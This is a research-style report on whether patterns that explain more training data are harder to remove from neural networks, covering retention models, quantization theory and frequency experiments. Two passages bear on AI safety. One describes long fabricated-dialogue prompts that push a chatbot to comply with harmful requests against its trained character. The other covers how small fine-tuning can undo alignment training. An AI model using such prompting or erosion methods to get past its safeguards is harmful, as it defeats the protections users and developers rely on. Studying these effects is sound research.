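# Are patterns that explain more of the training data harder to remove from a neural network?

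## What the claim says and how it could be false

One hypothesis about neural networks is that the more of the training data a pattern helps to predict, the harder it is to remove from the trained network. A pattern here is any regularity that a model can use for prediction, from a single fact, such as the capital of France, to a general rule, such as how to add. If the hypothesis is true, damage to the network should erase an obscure date before it erases counting or arithmetic, which are common examples of patterns expected to last.

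*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this claim in saying that patterns accounting for more of the variability in the data "may be more deeply encoded". But the evidence it cites mostly concerns how early and how reliably networks learn such patterns, which is a separate question from how hard the patterns are to remove.

### How training puts a pattern into the weights

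A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Language models have millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers that process the text one after another. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and about ten bits if it was 1/1000.

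Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. At each step an algorithm works out the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x[g_x]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_x$ for the gradient on one sample $x$. Developers first train the model this way on a huge, general body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more specific body of data. Developers often call it post-training when they use it to give the model a particular ability. All these stages change the same weights, so later training can destroy what the model learned earlier.

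Common patterns have an advantage because training averages gradients across samples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, illustrated this with two samples, $a$ and $b$. Suppose the network can fit each sample in two equally good ways, one specific to that sample and one that works for both. The summed gradient is then $g_{a_1} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$. The shared component, $g_{ab}$, counts twice, so the weights move further in that direction.

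Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the idea to whole computations. They call the share of samples that require a computation its demand, $p$, and estimate that the time a network takes to learn it is proportional to $\kappa/p$. The quantity $\kappa$, conditional complexity, measures how hard the computation is to build from those the network already has. For example, even if every sample requires $x^8$, a network may learn to compute it sooner by first learning to square. They also trained a network on 64 tasks of matched difficulty, each of which required it to determine whether certain bits in a string add up to an odd number. The network tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning).

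The advantage fades, however, because a sample that the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient. Chatterjee saw this happen in a network trained on handwritten digits with a quarter or half of the labels shuffled. The correctly labeled digits accounted for most of the progress at first, but once the network had fitted them, the digits with shuffled labels did. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that the reasoning about shared gradients therefore holds only at the very beginning of training, after which a small set of difficult samples strongly influences the overall gradient.

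So a pattern that occurs a million times does not receive a million full-sized updates. It may be learned mostly early on, with later updates only restoring it when other training has disturbed it. Those later updates could still matter. *Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) models training as reinforcement opposed by steady forgetting, so a pattern persists only if the data rebuild it as fast as it decays.

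### What "explains many samples" can mean

Suppose a training set contains one sentence copied 10,000 times, one fact stated in 10,000 different ways, and addition on 10,000 different sums (every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, for example). All three patterns have the same exposure count, which is the number of times a pattern occurs during training. They differ in diversity, which is the number of different contexts or instances in which a pattern occurs. The copied sentence has a diversity of one, while the fact and addition each have a diversity of 10,000. The diversity of the fact and of addition also differs in kind, because only the wording of the fact changes, while in addition the answer changes too.

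Another measure of how much a pattern explains is the total reduction in loss from learning it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's knowledge as a list of separate skills. If skill $k$ helps on a fraction $p_k$ of samples and lowers the loss on them from $b_k$ to $a_k$, then learning it lowers the average loss by $p_k(b_k - a_k)$.

Some made-up but reasonable figures show that this measure can give odd results. Suppose the copied sentence has 20 tokens, and a model that has never seen it has a loss of 4 bits on each. Memorizing the sentence saves 80 bits per copy, or 800,000 bits over all 10,000 copies. Knowing the fact might save 8 bits each time, on the one token that names the answer, for a total of 80,000. Being able to add saves a little over 7 bits per sum, for a total of somewhat more than 70,000. By this measure the copied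 sentence is the deepest pattern by a factor of about ten, but hardly anyone who finds the hypothesis plausible has such a pattern in mind.

Experiments with facts also suggest that the number and diversity of exposures have different effects. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new knowledge into the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Exact duplicates raised the probability of the right words more than paraphrases did, but the model lost that gain faster, and by the end of the run the two were about level. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating a text helped up to about 20 exposures, after which performance dropped sharply; with paraphrases, the improvement lasted to about 40. The benefit of paraphrasing appeared only in models with at least seven billion weights,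 and at one billion paraphrasing did slight harm. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several templates.

From here on, support means how much of the training data a pattern helps to predict. It combines exposure count, diversity and the gain per use. A broad pattern has high support across varied samples. A narrow pattern helps predict only a few samples or near-identical ones, so the copied sentence is narrow despite its 800,000 bits. Gao and colleagues use a related quantity, effective support, which is how often a pattern occurs multiplied by how much of it each occurrence restores. They warn that neither factor measures importance, since a superficial pattern may survive because it is frequent while a rare and meaningful fact does not.

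Addition raises a further difficulty because a network might not learn it as one pattern. It could store the 10,000 sums as separate facts, each with an exposure count of one. Michaud and colleagues say that predicting what follows "2534 + 7261 =" requires arithmetic, because memorization becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large enough. For sums of numbers below 100, memorization is quite feasible. The support of "addition" therefore depends on which computation the network has learned, and nobody can determine that from the training data alone.

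### What "deeply inscribed" can mean

Depth in this sense has nothing to do with later layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studied individual weights whose removal can ruin a model's predictions. In the 16-layer OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes of internal activity on each of 1,000 text samples. These positions range from layer 1 to layer 12.

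High accuracy is the weakest thing the phrase could mean, because two models can be equally good at something and lose it at very different rates. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small language models on general web text, then on texts about music, then on chemistry. They mixed varying amounts of the music data into the first stage, and in the second they trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models' losses on music were then nearly identical, but after the chemistry stage, the models trained on music data in the first stage had retained more of what they learned from it.

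A more useful meaning is survival. Robustness is how much of an ability survives a stated kind and amount of damage to the model, relative to its level before. An ability that falls from 90% to 45% has kept half of its level; one that falls from 40% to 30% has kept three quarters and is the more robust of the two, although it was never as good. Damage covers any change to a trained model that may weaken an ability:

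- random noise in the weights;
- pruning, which sets weights to zero;
- quantization, which stores weights at lower precision;
- weight editing, which alters chosen parts of the weights directly;
- further training on other data;
- unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact.

The definition of "harder to remove" has to specify the kind of damage, because a pattern may survive noise but not further training. Noise changes the weights in no particular direction, whereas further training changes them in directions that fit the new data.

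The amount matters just as much. For example, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a four-billion-weight model on 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

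The benefit of diversity seems to come from varying the examples of later facts, not those of the early facts being tested. In a follow-up, the researchers separately changed how they taught one early fact and the ten facts after it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the early one by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the early fact itself made no clear difference. Repeated statements also moved the weights further, so they may simply have done more damage to the early facts.

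O'Neill and colleagues also found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact still kept 69% of the likelihood it had gained when the model first learned the fact. Failing to answer is therefore weak evidence of erasure. Relearning, the return of a removed ability with further training, is a better test because its speed shows how much of the ability was left. The retained likelihood suggests that these facts might return quickly, but the researchers did not show that anyone could recover them.

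Some people would also call a pattern deep if it turns up in every network trained on similar data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss the view that such recurring structures reflect the world more than they reflect any particular model, and cite work against it. Recurrence is evidence about which patterns training finds, but a pattern could appear in every network and still be easy to delete from each.

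Jan Kulveit's essay "A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology" (December 2024) presents an informal idea similar to the hypothesis. Based on long conversations with chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude, Kulveit distinguishes a surface layer of reflex-like responses, a character layer that holds the model's stable persona, and beneath them a predictive ground layer that models text in general. Deeper layers can override shallower ones. For example, a very long prompt full of invented dialogue, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, can lead a model to continue the pattern against its trained character. The idea is similar to the hypothesis because the ground layer draws on the broadest data. But this overriding happens inside a conversation, while the weights stay fixed, and the essay is a rough sketch from experience that doesn't measure what survives when the weights change.

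### Three rival explanations

Suppose that common patterns do turn out to be more robust. Support need not be the reason.

The claim under examination is the support hypothesis, that high support itself makes a pattern robust. This may be because the network builds a sturdier computation when varied examples require it. The hypothesis predicts that if a model handles two patterns with equal confidence, and the computations are equally delicate, the pattern with more support will survive more damage.

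According to the margin hypothesis, support only gives a pattern a wider margin before any damage. The margin is how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. If damage shrinks the margin by two points, an answer that started with a margin of five stays right, while one that started with a margin of one becomes wrong. Frequent patterns have wider margins because the model has trained on them more, and on this view the wider margins fully explain any extra difficulty in removing them. A rare fact trained until its margin equals that of a common fact should then be just as hard to remove.

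A result from Feng and colleagues counts against this. They took a public, instruction-trained model with seven billion weights and trained it further on chemistry. Among instruction examples that the model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot those already familiar after pretraining about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because equal loss does not guarantee equal margin. Also, "familiar" here meant that the pretrained model had a low loss on the example, which may be as true of bland, predictable text as of text with high support.

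Another of their experiments is hard to explain under either the margin or the support hypothesis. Every model was trained on the music data exactly once, and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. Models that got more of the data in pretraining were worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. Timing evidently has its own effect, so a fair test of support has to hold timing fixed.

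Under what might be called the implementation hypothesis, a pattern's robustness depends on how precise its computation has to be and how much redundancy the network has for it, regardless of how much of the training data the pattern explains. A sum is wrong if one digit is wrong, so a disturbance to the network can cause errors in addition even if it is too small to ruin a paragraph. If several parts of the network can each supply an answer, losing one does little harm. The hypothesis therefore predicts that broad patterns that require precision will break early, and that narrow patterns with several backups will last.

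The super weights show that a very broad ability can have little redundancy. When Subramanian and colleagues set a few of them to zero in OLMo-1B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose more than 3,600-fold. Prediction collapsed in all five models where they used positions identified by earlier research. In five others they chose weights by size alone and saw no effect, so the weakness may not be universal. The damage also depends on targeting those particular weights, which modest random noise would rarely disable. Narrow abilities fail along with broad ones, so the collapse doesn't show that broad patterns are more fragile.

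Arithmetic is a sharper test. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing a model's weights easily damages its arithmetic, and offers two explanations. The model may have memorized the sums, or exact calculation may rely on narrowly used directions in the weights. If the model memorized the sums, the result doesn't count against the support hypothesis, because each sum is then a separate, narrow pattern. If the model calculates them, a broad pattern was easy to break, which favors the implementation hypothesis.

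The three hypotheses can all be partly right, and a correlation between frequency and survival is consistent with any of them. The support hypothesis would be false if patterns with more support were no more robust than patterns with less support but the same margin, timing and type of computation. If they were more robust to noise but not to further training, the claim would hold only for damage from noise.

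## Theoretical reasons to expect the effect, and their limits

Gao and colleagues' model of reinforcement and steady forgetting is the theory closest to the support hypothesis. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, causes this forgetting directly, and interference from other updates may have a similar effect. The model gives an exact formula for how strongly a network holds a pattern of a given frequency. Under this formula, frequent patterns are stronger, but in a way that fits the margin hypothesis better than the support hypothesis.

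### A balance between reinforcement and forgetting

In the simplest version, every pattern has its own strength $w$, which is 0 before training and would be 1 if the network learned the pattern fully. The pattern occurs at each step with probability $p$. When it occurs, training closes a fraction $\eta$ (the step size, or learning rate) of the gap between its strength and 1. Forgetting then removes a fraction $d$ of the strength, whether or not the pattern occurred:

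$$w_{t+1} = (1-d)\,\big[\,w_t + \eta\, x_t\,(1 - w_t)\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the pattern occurs at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Since $x_t$ equals $p$ on average, the average strength settles at the value that stays the same from one step to the next when $p$ replaces $x_t$. Solving for that value gives

$$w^* = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta p}{d + (1-d)\,\eta p}$$

Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.0001$. A pattern that occurs on one step in 10,000 settles at a strength of about 0.09. A pattern that occurs 100 times as often, on one step in 100, settles at about 0.91, only ten times the strength.

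A pattern that occurs once per 1,000 steps settles at a strength of 0.5, the halfway point. Forgetting removes about a tenth of its strength between occurrences, and each occurrence closes a tenth of the gap, so the two cancel when strength and gap are equal. Above that frequency, the returns diminish quickly. A pattern that occurs on one step in ten settles at 0.99, barely stronger than one that occurs on one step in 100. If counting and arithmetic are both far above the halfway point, the formula predicts almost no difference between them, even if one is much more common.

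The patterns also take time to reach the balance. Starting from zero strength, the frequent pattern gets most of the way there in about 1,000 steps, while the rare one needs about 10,000. After the first 1,000 steps, their average strengths are 0.61 and 0.009, a ratio of more than 60. So frequency makes a larger relative difference in a short training run than in a long one.

The timing of the occurrences also matters. With these figures, an occurrence 10,000 steps before the end of training leaves only 37% as much strength as one at the end. Two patterns with the same number of occurrences can therefore finish with different strengths, as Gao and colleagues confirmed in a small network.

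### Patterns that share weights

Real networks don't set aside a separate number for each pattern. In a second version of the theory, the patterns share the weights of a linear model, which predicts by adding up the features of an input, each multiplied by a weight. The quantity that replaces frequency comes from the second-moment matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, which records how often and how strongly each pair of features occurs together in the inputs $x$. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in which the weights can move independently of one another. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each direction measures how much the data bear on it. Every direction then obeys the same equation as before, with $\lambda$ in place of $p$, and the model keeps this fraction of what it would learn without forgetting:

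$$f(\lambda) = \frac{(1-d)\,\eta\lambda}{d + (1-d)\,\eta\lambda}$$

Suppose 100 patterns each occur on one step in 10,000. Each input has two features, both with a value of 1: one shared by all the patterns and one unique to its pattern. The direction dominated by the shared feature has an eigenvalue of 0.0101, while the directions that only tell the patterns apart have eigenvalues of 0.0001. With the same $\eta$ and $d$ as before, the model keeps about 91% of the component along the first direction and 9% of those along the others. So what many rare patterns have in common can survive even though each pattern would nearly vanish on its own. This is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting broad patterns to last.

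Under this formula, however, diversity in itself doesn't make a pattern harder to remove. If one of those inputs occurred as often as all 100 together, its direction would have an eigenvalue of 0.02, and the model would keep 95% of it. By the same formula, a sentence repeated 10,000 times in the training data should be at least as hard to remove as a rule that appears there in 10,000 forms.

The shared-weight version also takes the features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn them. Gao and colleagues have not yet tested this version. The simpler formula also transfers poorly to nonlinear networks. It predicts that the frequency a pattern needs to be retained is proportional to the decay rate, but in a small nonlinear network that frequency rose roughly with the cube of the decay rate.

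When the loss is the squared error, the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is also proportional to the curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. In the example, the same small movement of the weights raises the average loss about 100 times as much along the shared direction as along one of the others, mainly because all 100 patterns depend on the shared direction and so more samples are affected. A test that compares broad and narrow patterns should therefore measure the harm per use of each pattern, because the average loss would make broad patterns look more fragile than they are.

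### What happens when a pattern stops occurring

These formulas describe strength while training continues, but the hypothesis is about what survives damage afterward. Gao and colleagues don't work out that case, so the figures that follow are this report's own calculations from their equation.

Suppose both patterns stop occurring. Then $x_t$ is always 0, and each pattern's strength is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps, both have 37% of their former strength. If robustness is the share of strength that survives, the frequent pattern is no more robust than the rare one.

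A difference appears only if a pattern must have some minimum strength for the model to use it. If that minimum is 0.05, the frequent pattern lasts about 29,000 steps and the rare one about 6,000, so a pattern that is 100 times as frequent lasts less than five times as long.

| Occurrence during training | Strength when training settles | Steps until strength falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 10 | 0.99 | 29,900 |
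| 1 step in 100 | 0.91 | 29,000 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 0.50 | 23,000 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 0.09 | 6,000 |

Strength can't exceed 1, so with the minimum assumed above, no pattern lasts more than about 30,000 steps. The ratio between how long the two patterns last depends heavily on that minimum. If it were 0.09, the rare pattern would last about 100 steps and the frequent one 23,000. If it were 0.001, they would last 45,000 and 68,000. The gap is about 23,000 steps in every case, because that is how long the stronger pattern takes to shrink to the weaker one's starting strength.

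All this agrees with the margin hypothesis, which predicts that the two patterns would last equally long if someone trained the network on the rare pattern until its strength was also 0.91.

Other kinds of damage change the numbers but not that conclusion. If unlearning trained the strength toward zero, with each example removing a tenth of what remains, it would take 28 examples to make the frequent pattern unusable and six for the rare one. A single random disturbance would have to be about 21 times as large to disable the frequent pattern as to disable the rare one. In each case, a rare pattern with the same starting strength as the frequent one would be just as hard to remove.

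The equation does suggest one way support could protect a pattern independently of its starting strength. A broad pattern, such as one in grammar or numbers, usually keeps occurring in later training data. Suppose both patterns keep occurring at a tenth of their old frequency. The frequent one then declines toward 0.5 and stays usable indefinitely, while the rare one falls below 0.05 after about 7,000 steps. In a comparison of the two models, the frequent pattern would outlast the rare one because the new data kept rebuilding it. Experimenters therefore need to remove both patterns from the new data, or at least count how often they occur there, before they can attribute survival to how the network stored them.

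### What a pattern costs to store

A separate argument starts from the limited capacity of a network. Storing a pattern takes up some of that capacity, so it is worthwhile only if

$$\text{number of uses} \times \text{bits saved per use} > \text{bits needed to store it}$$

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best account of some data is the one that requires the fewest bits in total to write down both the account and whatever it leaves unexplained.

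Gao and colleagues connect the storage argument to forgetting. When $d$ and $\eta$ are small, training with decay approximately minimizes the loss plus a penalty $\frac{d}{2\eta}\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the size of the weights $W$. Under some standard approximations, that penalty represents the number of bits needed to record the weights. In the linear model, minimizing the sum gives almost exactly the formula for $f(\lambda)$, so in this form the storage argument restates the retention law and adds no independent support.

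The simple inequality is still useful because it explains why diversity might determine what kind of pattern a network learns. Storing the copied sentence from the earlier example takes roughly 80 bits and saves 80 bits per copy, so it reduces the total number of bits from about the second copy. For addition, the network could store either a table, at a little over 7 bits for each different sum, or a general procedure. If the procedure took 5,000 bits (an invented figure), it would take fewer bits than the table once the data contained more than about 700 different sums. Repeating the same sums wouldn't change this comparison, since the table needs to hold each of them only once.

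But the inequality shows only whether a pattern is worth storing, not how hard it is to remove. Patterns satisfy it whether they save one bit more than they take to store or a million bits more, and in either case one copy is enough.

Efficient storage might even make broad patterns more fragile. A file compressor writes a common phrase once and replaces later occurrences with short references to it. Damage to that one copy corrupts every passage that uses the phrase, so it does more harm than damage to a rare phrase. Protecting the common phrase would require spare copies, which compression is meant to eliminate. Networks sometimes have spare copies of a computation, but in those cases the redundancy explains the robustness, not the efficient storage, as the implementation hypothesis predicts.

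### The quantization model and what later work made of it

The best-known theory relating frequency to learning, the quantization model, also treats skills as taking up capacity in a network. Michaud and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to try to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. In the model, a network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most used skills first. If the frequency of the $k$-th most used skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then once a network has learned the first $n$ skills, its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

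Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill needs the same number of weights, $C$, so a network of $N$ weights has room for about $N/C$ skills. Frequency determines which skills the network learns, but has no further effect. With the value of $\alpha$ they measured in Pythia, a family of open language models, the most used skill would be about 1,800 times as frequent as the thousandth most used. A network that had learned both would still use $C$ weights for each. Their theoretical model has no quantity that could represent one skill being harder to remove than another.

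"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes its riskiest assumption as the idea that everything a network learns comes in discrete units. In the Pythia models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many skills at once. The paper also assumes that skills are independent, and much of the later work has focused on that assumption.

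*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed that skills can be far from independent. Networks were trained to determine whether 16 particular bits in a string added up to an odd number. When the training data also included the same task for each of four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit task. When the data contained only the 16-bit task, none of 40 learned it, even after two billion samples. The paper describes the task as fairly contrived, but the result suggests that the support of a simple skill should include the samples that require harder skills built on it. Removing the simple skill might then damage the harder ones too, if the finished network still relies on the simple skill.

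Whether two tasks share a computation may depend on the data. Minniti and colleagues, whose theory replaces frequency with frequency divided by difficulty, varied how often a simple task and a harder one built on it appeared in training. When the harder task was only slightly more common, the networks learned the simple one first. When it was five times as common, most learned the harder task first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the simple one. The same two tasks can therefore produce a shared computation in one network and separate computations in another.

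Treating skills as independent may still be a reasonable approximation in some cases. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that the weights useful for frequent skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. The network would then largely finish learning one skill before starting the next, so the skills would interfere little with each other.

How much faster a network learns more frequent patterns depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. They used Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The quantization model implies that the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. In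 a simplified version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent came close to the predicted ratio. The retention formulas of Gao and colleagues also assume ordinary gradient descent, so they may overestimate the effect of frequency in a network trained with Adam.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model's treatment of repeated data to cases where developers run out of new text. It assumes that each skill must appear in a minimum number of distinct tokens before a network can learn it. Under this assumption, further passes over the same text add no new rare skills. This is another reason to separate diversity from exposure count, although it concerns learning rather than removal.

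Real language models learn tasks in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. They learned copying first and arithmetic with several steps late, after simple facts about the world. Networks are supposed to learn deep patterns early, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that arithmetic is one of the deepest patterns.

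The order in which a network learns patterns is relevant to how hard they are to remove only if the patterns it learns first are also the last it loses. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the quantization model.

### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo alignment training, the later stage in which developers train a model to behave as intended, for example by refusing harmful requests. They argue that what a model learned from a large dataset is harder to change than what it learned from a small one, a property they call elasticity.

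The theorem treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits. Let the first dataset, such as the pretraining data, be $k$ times as large as the second, such as the alignment data. Now add a third dataset that is much smaller than either, with $l$ standing for its size relative to the second. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

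$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor." The change in compression of each dataset is thus inversely proportional to its size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the added dataset should change the compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one, and the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness.

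This would come close to proving the support hypothesis if the size of a dataset could stand in for the support of a pattern, but for several reasons it can't.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas actual fine-tuning happens afterward, on the new data alone. A thousand new samples are a negligible share of a huge joint training set, but they are all of the data during fine-tuning. In the retention model, the danger of forgetting arises when the pretraining patterns stop occurring, which never happens in the case the theorem covers. The paper's fine-tuning experiments do train in sequence, so they have to be judged as evidence separate from the theorem.

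The model in the theorem is also highly idealized and has no weights that could be damaged. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree of all its possible token sequences, each with a probability, and assume that the model reproduces the top layers of the tree perfectly. Each sum would be a separate branch, so the tree cannot represent a general procedure for addition. Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities in different datasets are independent. This excludes any pattern that pretraining and alignment data share, such as English grammar, though the hypothesis is about patterns of this kind. The limitation they emphasize is a further assumption, that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are far more likely than the rest.

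The proof also wrongly drops a term as large as the result when working out the change for the large dataset. Keeping the term preserves the 1-to-$k$ ratio between the sizes of the two changes, but reverses the direction of the change for the large dataset. The paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the code length, so an increase in $\gamma_2$ means that the model compresses the small dataset better after the addition. Both directions make sense given the assumptions, because adding unrelated data makes the model's predictions more even, which slightly hurts the dataset that dominated them and helps the one that had little influence. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how much compression changes, but not the claim that a model forgets its alignment data first.

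Finally, the size of a dataset is a poor substitute for support. Pretraining data contain both grammar, which helps with almost every sentence, and obscure dates that occur once, but the theorem gives only an average over all the data. Treating all the texts that use a given pattern as a dataset wouldn't solve this, because the theorem requires datasets that don't overlap, and a single sentence can involve grammar, counting and a date. The theorem therefore can't show whether arithmetic is harder to remove from a model than a date it learned from the same text.

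## Training models with known pattern frequencies

In ordinary training data, common patterns differ from rare ones in more than frequency. They may also be shorter, simpler or easier to infer from other text. This makes it hard to tell, for example, whether a language model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble*.

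Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on data they have constructed. They know exactly how often each pattern occurs, and they can choose at random which patterns occur often, so that the frequent ones don't tend to be simpler. They can also vary diversity and timing separately. Training is expensive, so most of these models are very small.

### Frequency and forgetting in a small network

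To test their retention law, Gao and colleagues trained a network of 13,880 weights on 512 arbitrary associations, each linking an identifier to one of eight labels. The most common association occurred about 120 times as often as the rarest. All eight labels were equally common overall, so the network couldn't succeed by guessing the most common one.

They then picked a quarter of the associations, from common to rare, and multiplied their sampling weight by 1, 2, 4 or 8. They combined each weight with seven rates of weight decay and five random starting points, for 140 runs. An association counted as retained if the network gave the right label a probability of at least 0.5 at the end of training. The table shows the share of the 32 rarest reweighted associations that were retained.

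| Share of each weight removed per step | Sampling weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.006 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.009 | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.819 |
| 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

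Frequency had a large effect at a decay of 0.012 but little effect at either extreme. The network learned and kept even the rarest associations without decay, and lost them at every sampling weight with strong decay. Because the total number of samples was fixed, a sampling weight of 8 raised the frequency of each rare association only 3.4-fold, from about 50 occurrences to about 170.

The size of the jump from 0.013 to 0.819 depends partly on the probability threshold the researchers chose for retention. With a threshold of 0.6, the share retained would have risen only from 0 to 0.125. Across all the reweighted associations, the average probability of the right label rose by 0.177. Some of the "lost" associations may still have produced the right answer, since a probability of 0.45 is often the highest among eight labels. The network's confidence was therefore the main thing that changed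 with frequency, as the margin hypothesis predicts.

The retention law correctly predicted the direction of these effects but not their size. The frequency an association needed rose much more steeply with decay than the law predicts. The law's ratio of reinforcement to decay also predicted the probabilities less accurately (with a typical error of 0.177) than a curve fitted to the decay rate alone (0.107). Frequency does help to predict what the network retains, because a flexible curve that used both frequency and decay had an error of only 0.041.

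Another experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to memorized identifiers. Each input combined an entity, a relation and one of four templates, and the correct label depended only on the entity and the relation. Training covered each entity–relation pair in three templates, and the test used the fourth. Raising the sampling weight from 1 to 4 increased the probability of the correct label in the unseen template by 0.165 without decay, 0.374 at a moderate decay rate and 0.055 at the highest rate tested.

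### The same samples in a different order

Gao and colleagues next changed only the order of the training samples. About 36% of the samples were extra repetitions of the selected associations, which the researchers placed at the beginning of training, spread evenly or saved for the end. At a decay of 0.012, the average probability of the right label for the selected associations was 0.416 with early repetition, 0.642 with even spacing and 0.724 with late repetition. Without decay, the early and late averages differed by only 0.019.

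The size of the effect isn't surprising at this rate of decay. Training continued for 383 steps after the early repetitions, enough for decay alone to shrink a weight to about 1% of its value. The network presumably retained the selected associations as well as it did because they still occurred in the remaining data.

In the late schedule, the associations that the researchers hadn't selected were absent from the last 217 steps. Their average probability ended at 0.140, barely above the 0.125 expected from guessing, and almost none still met the criterion for retention. Before those steps, the most common had each occurred about 3,300 times and the rarest about 30 times, so a hundredfold difference in exposure gave no useful protection. This is some evidence against the support hypothesis, but the damage was severe. Decay alone would have reduced the weights to about 7% of their values,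 and a milder test might have revealed a difference.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect of timing in much larger models. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one billion weights, repeating each text up to 256 times. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more of them than when they were spread throughout training.

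Forgetting in large models may not follow the retention law, however. Under that law, a fact would lose the same fraction at every step, but *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* reports that facts fade according to a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Under a power law, more of a fact remains after a long period than the early losses would suggest.

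### How much a network stores at 100 and 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how the total knowledge a network can hold depends on how often it sees each fact in training. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contained about 48 bits of information. The researchers trained models with between one million and half a billion weights on these biographies and used the losses to calculate how many bits each model had stored.

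Cutting the number of exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100 only halved the amount the models could store, from about 2 bits per weight to about 1. When the facts required no more than 1.8 bits per weight, models with 1,000 exposures learned nearly all of them, so further repetition would have added little.

Varying the wording had little effect on the amount stored. When every person had one fixed biography, the models stored slightly less factual information, apparently because they used some of their capacity to memorize sentence structure. The larger benefit of varied wording is that models can then answer questions about the facts. Wei and colleagues saw a related effect in a model with eight billion weights. After many exposures, the model was better at supplying personal details from a name alone if it had trained on paraphrased biographies rather than exact copies.

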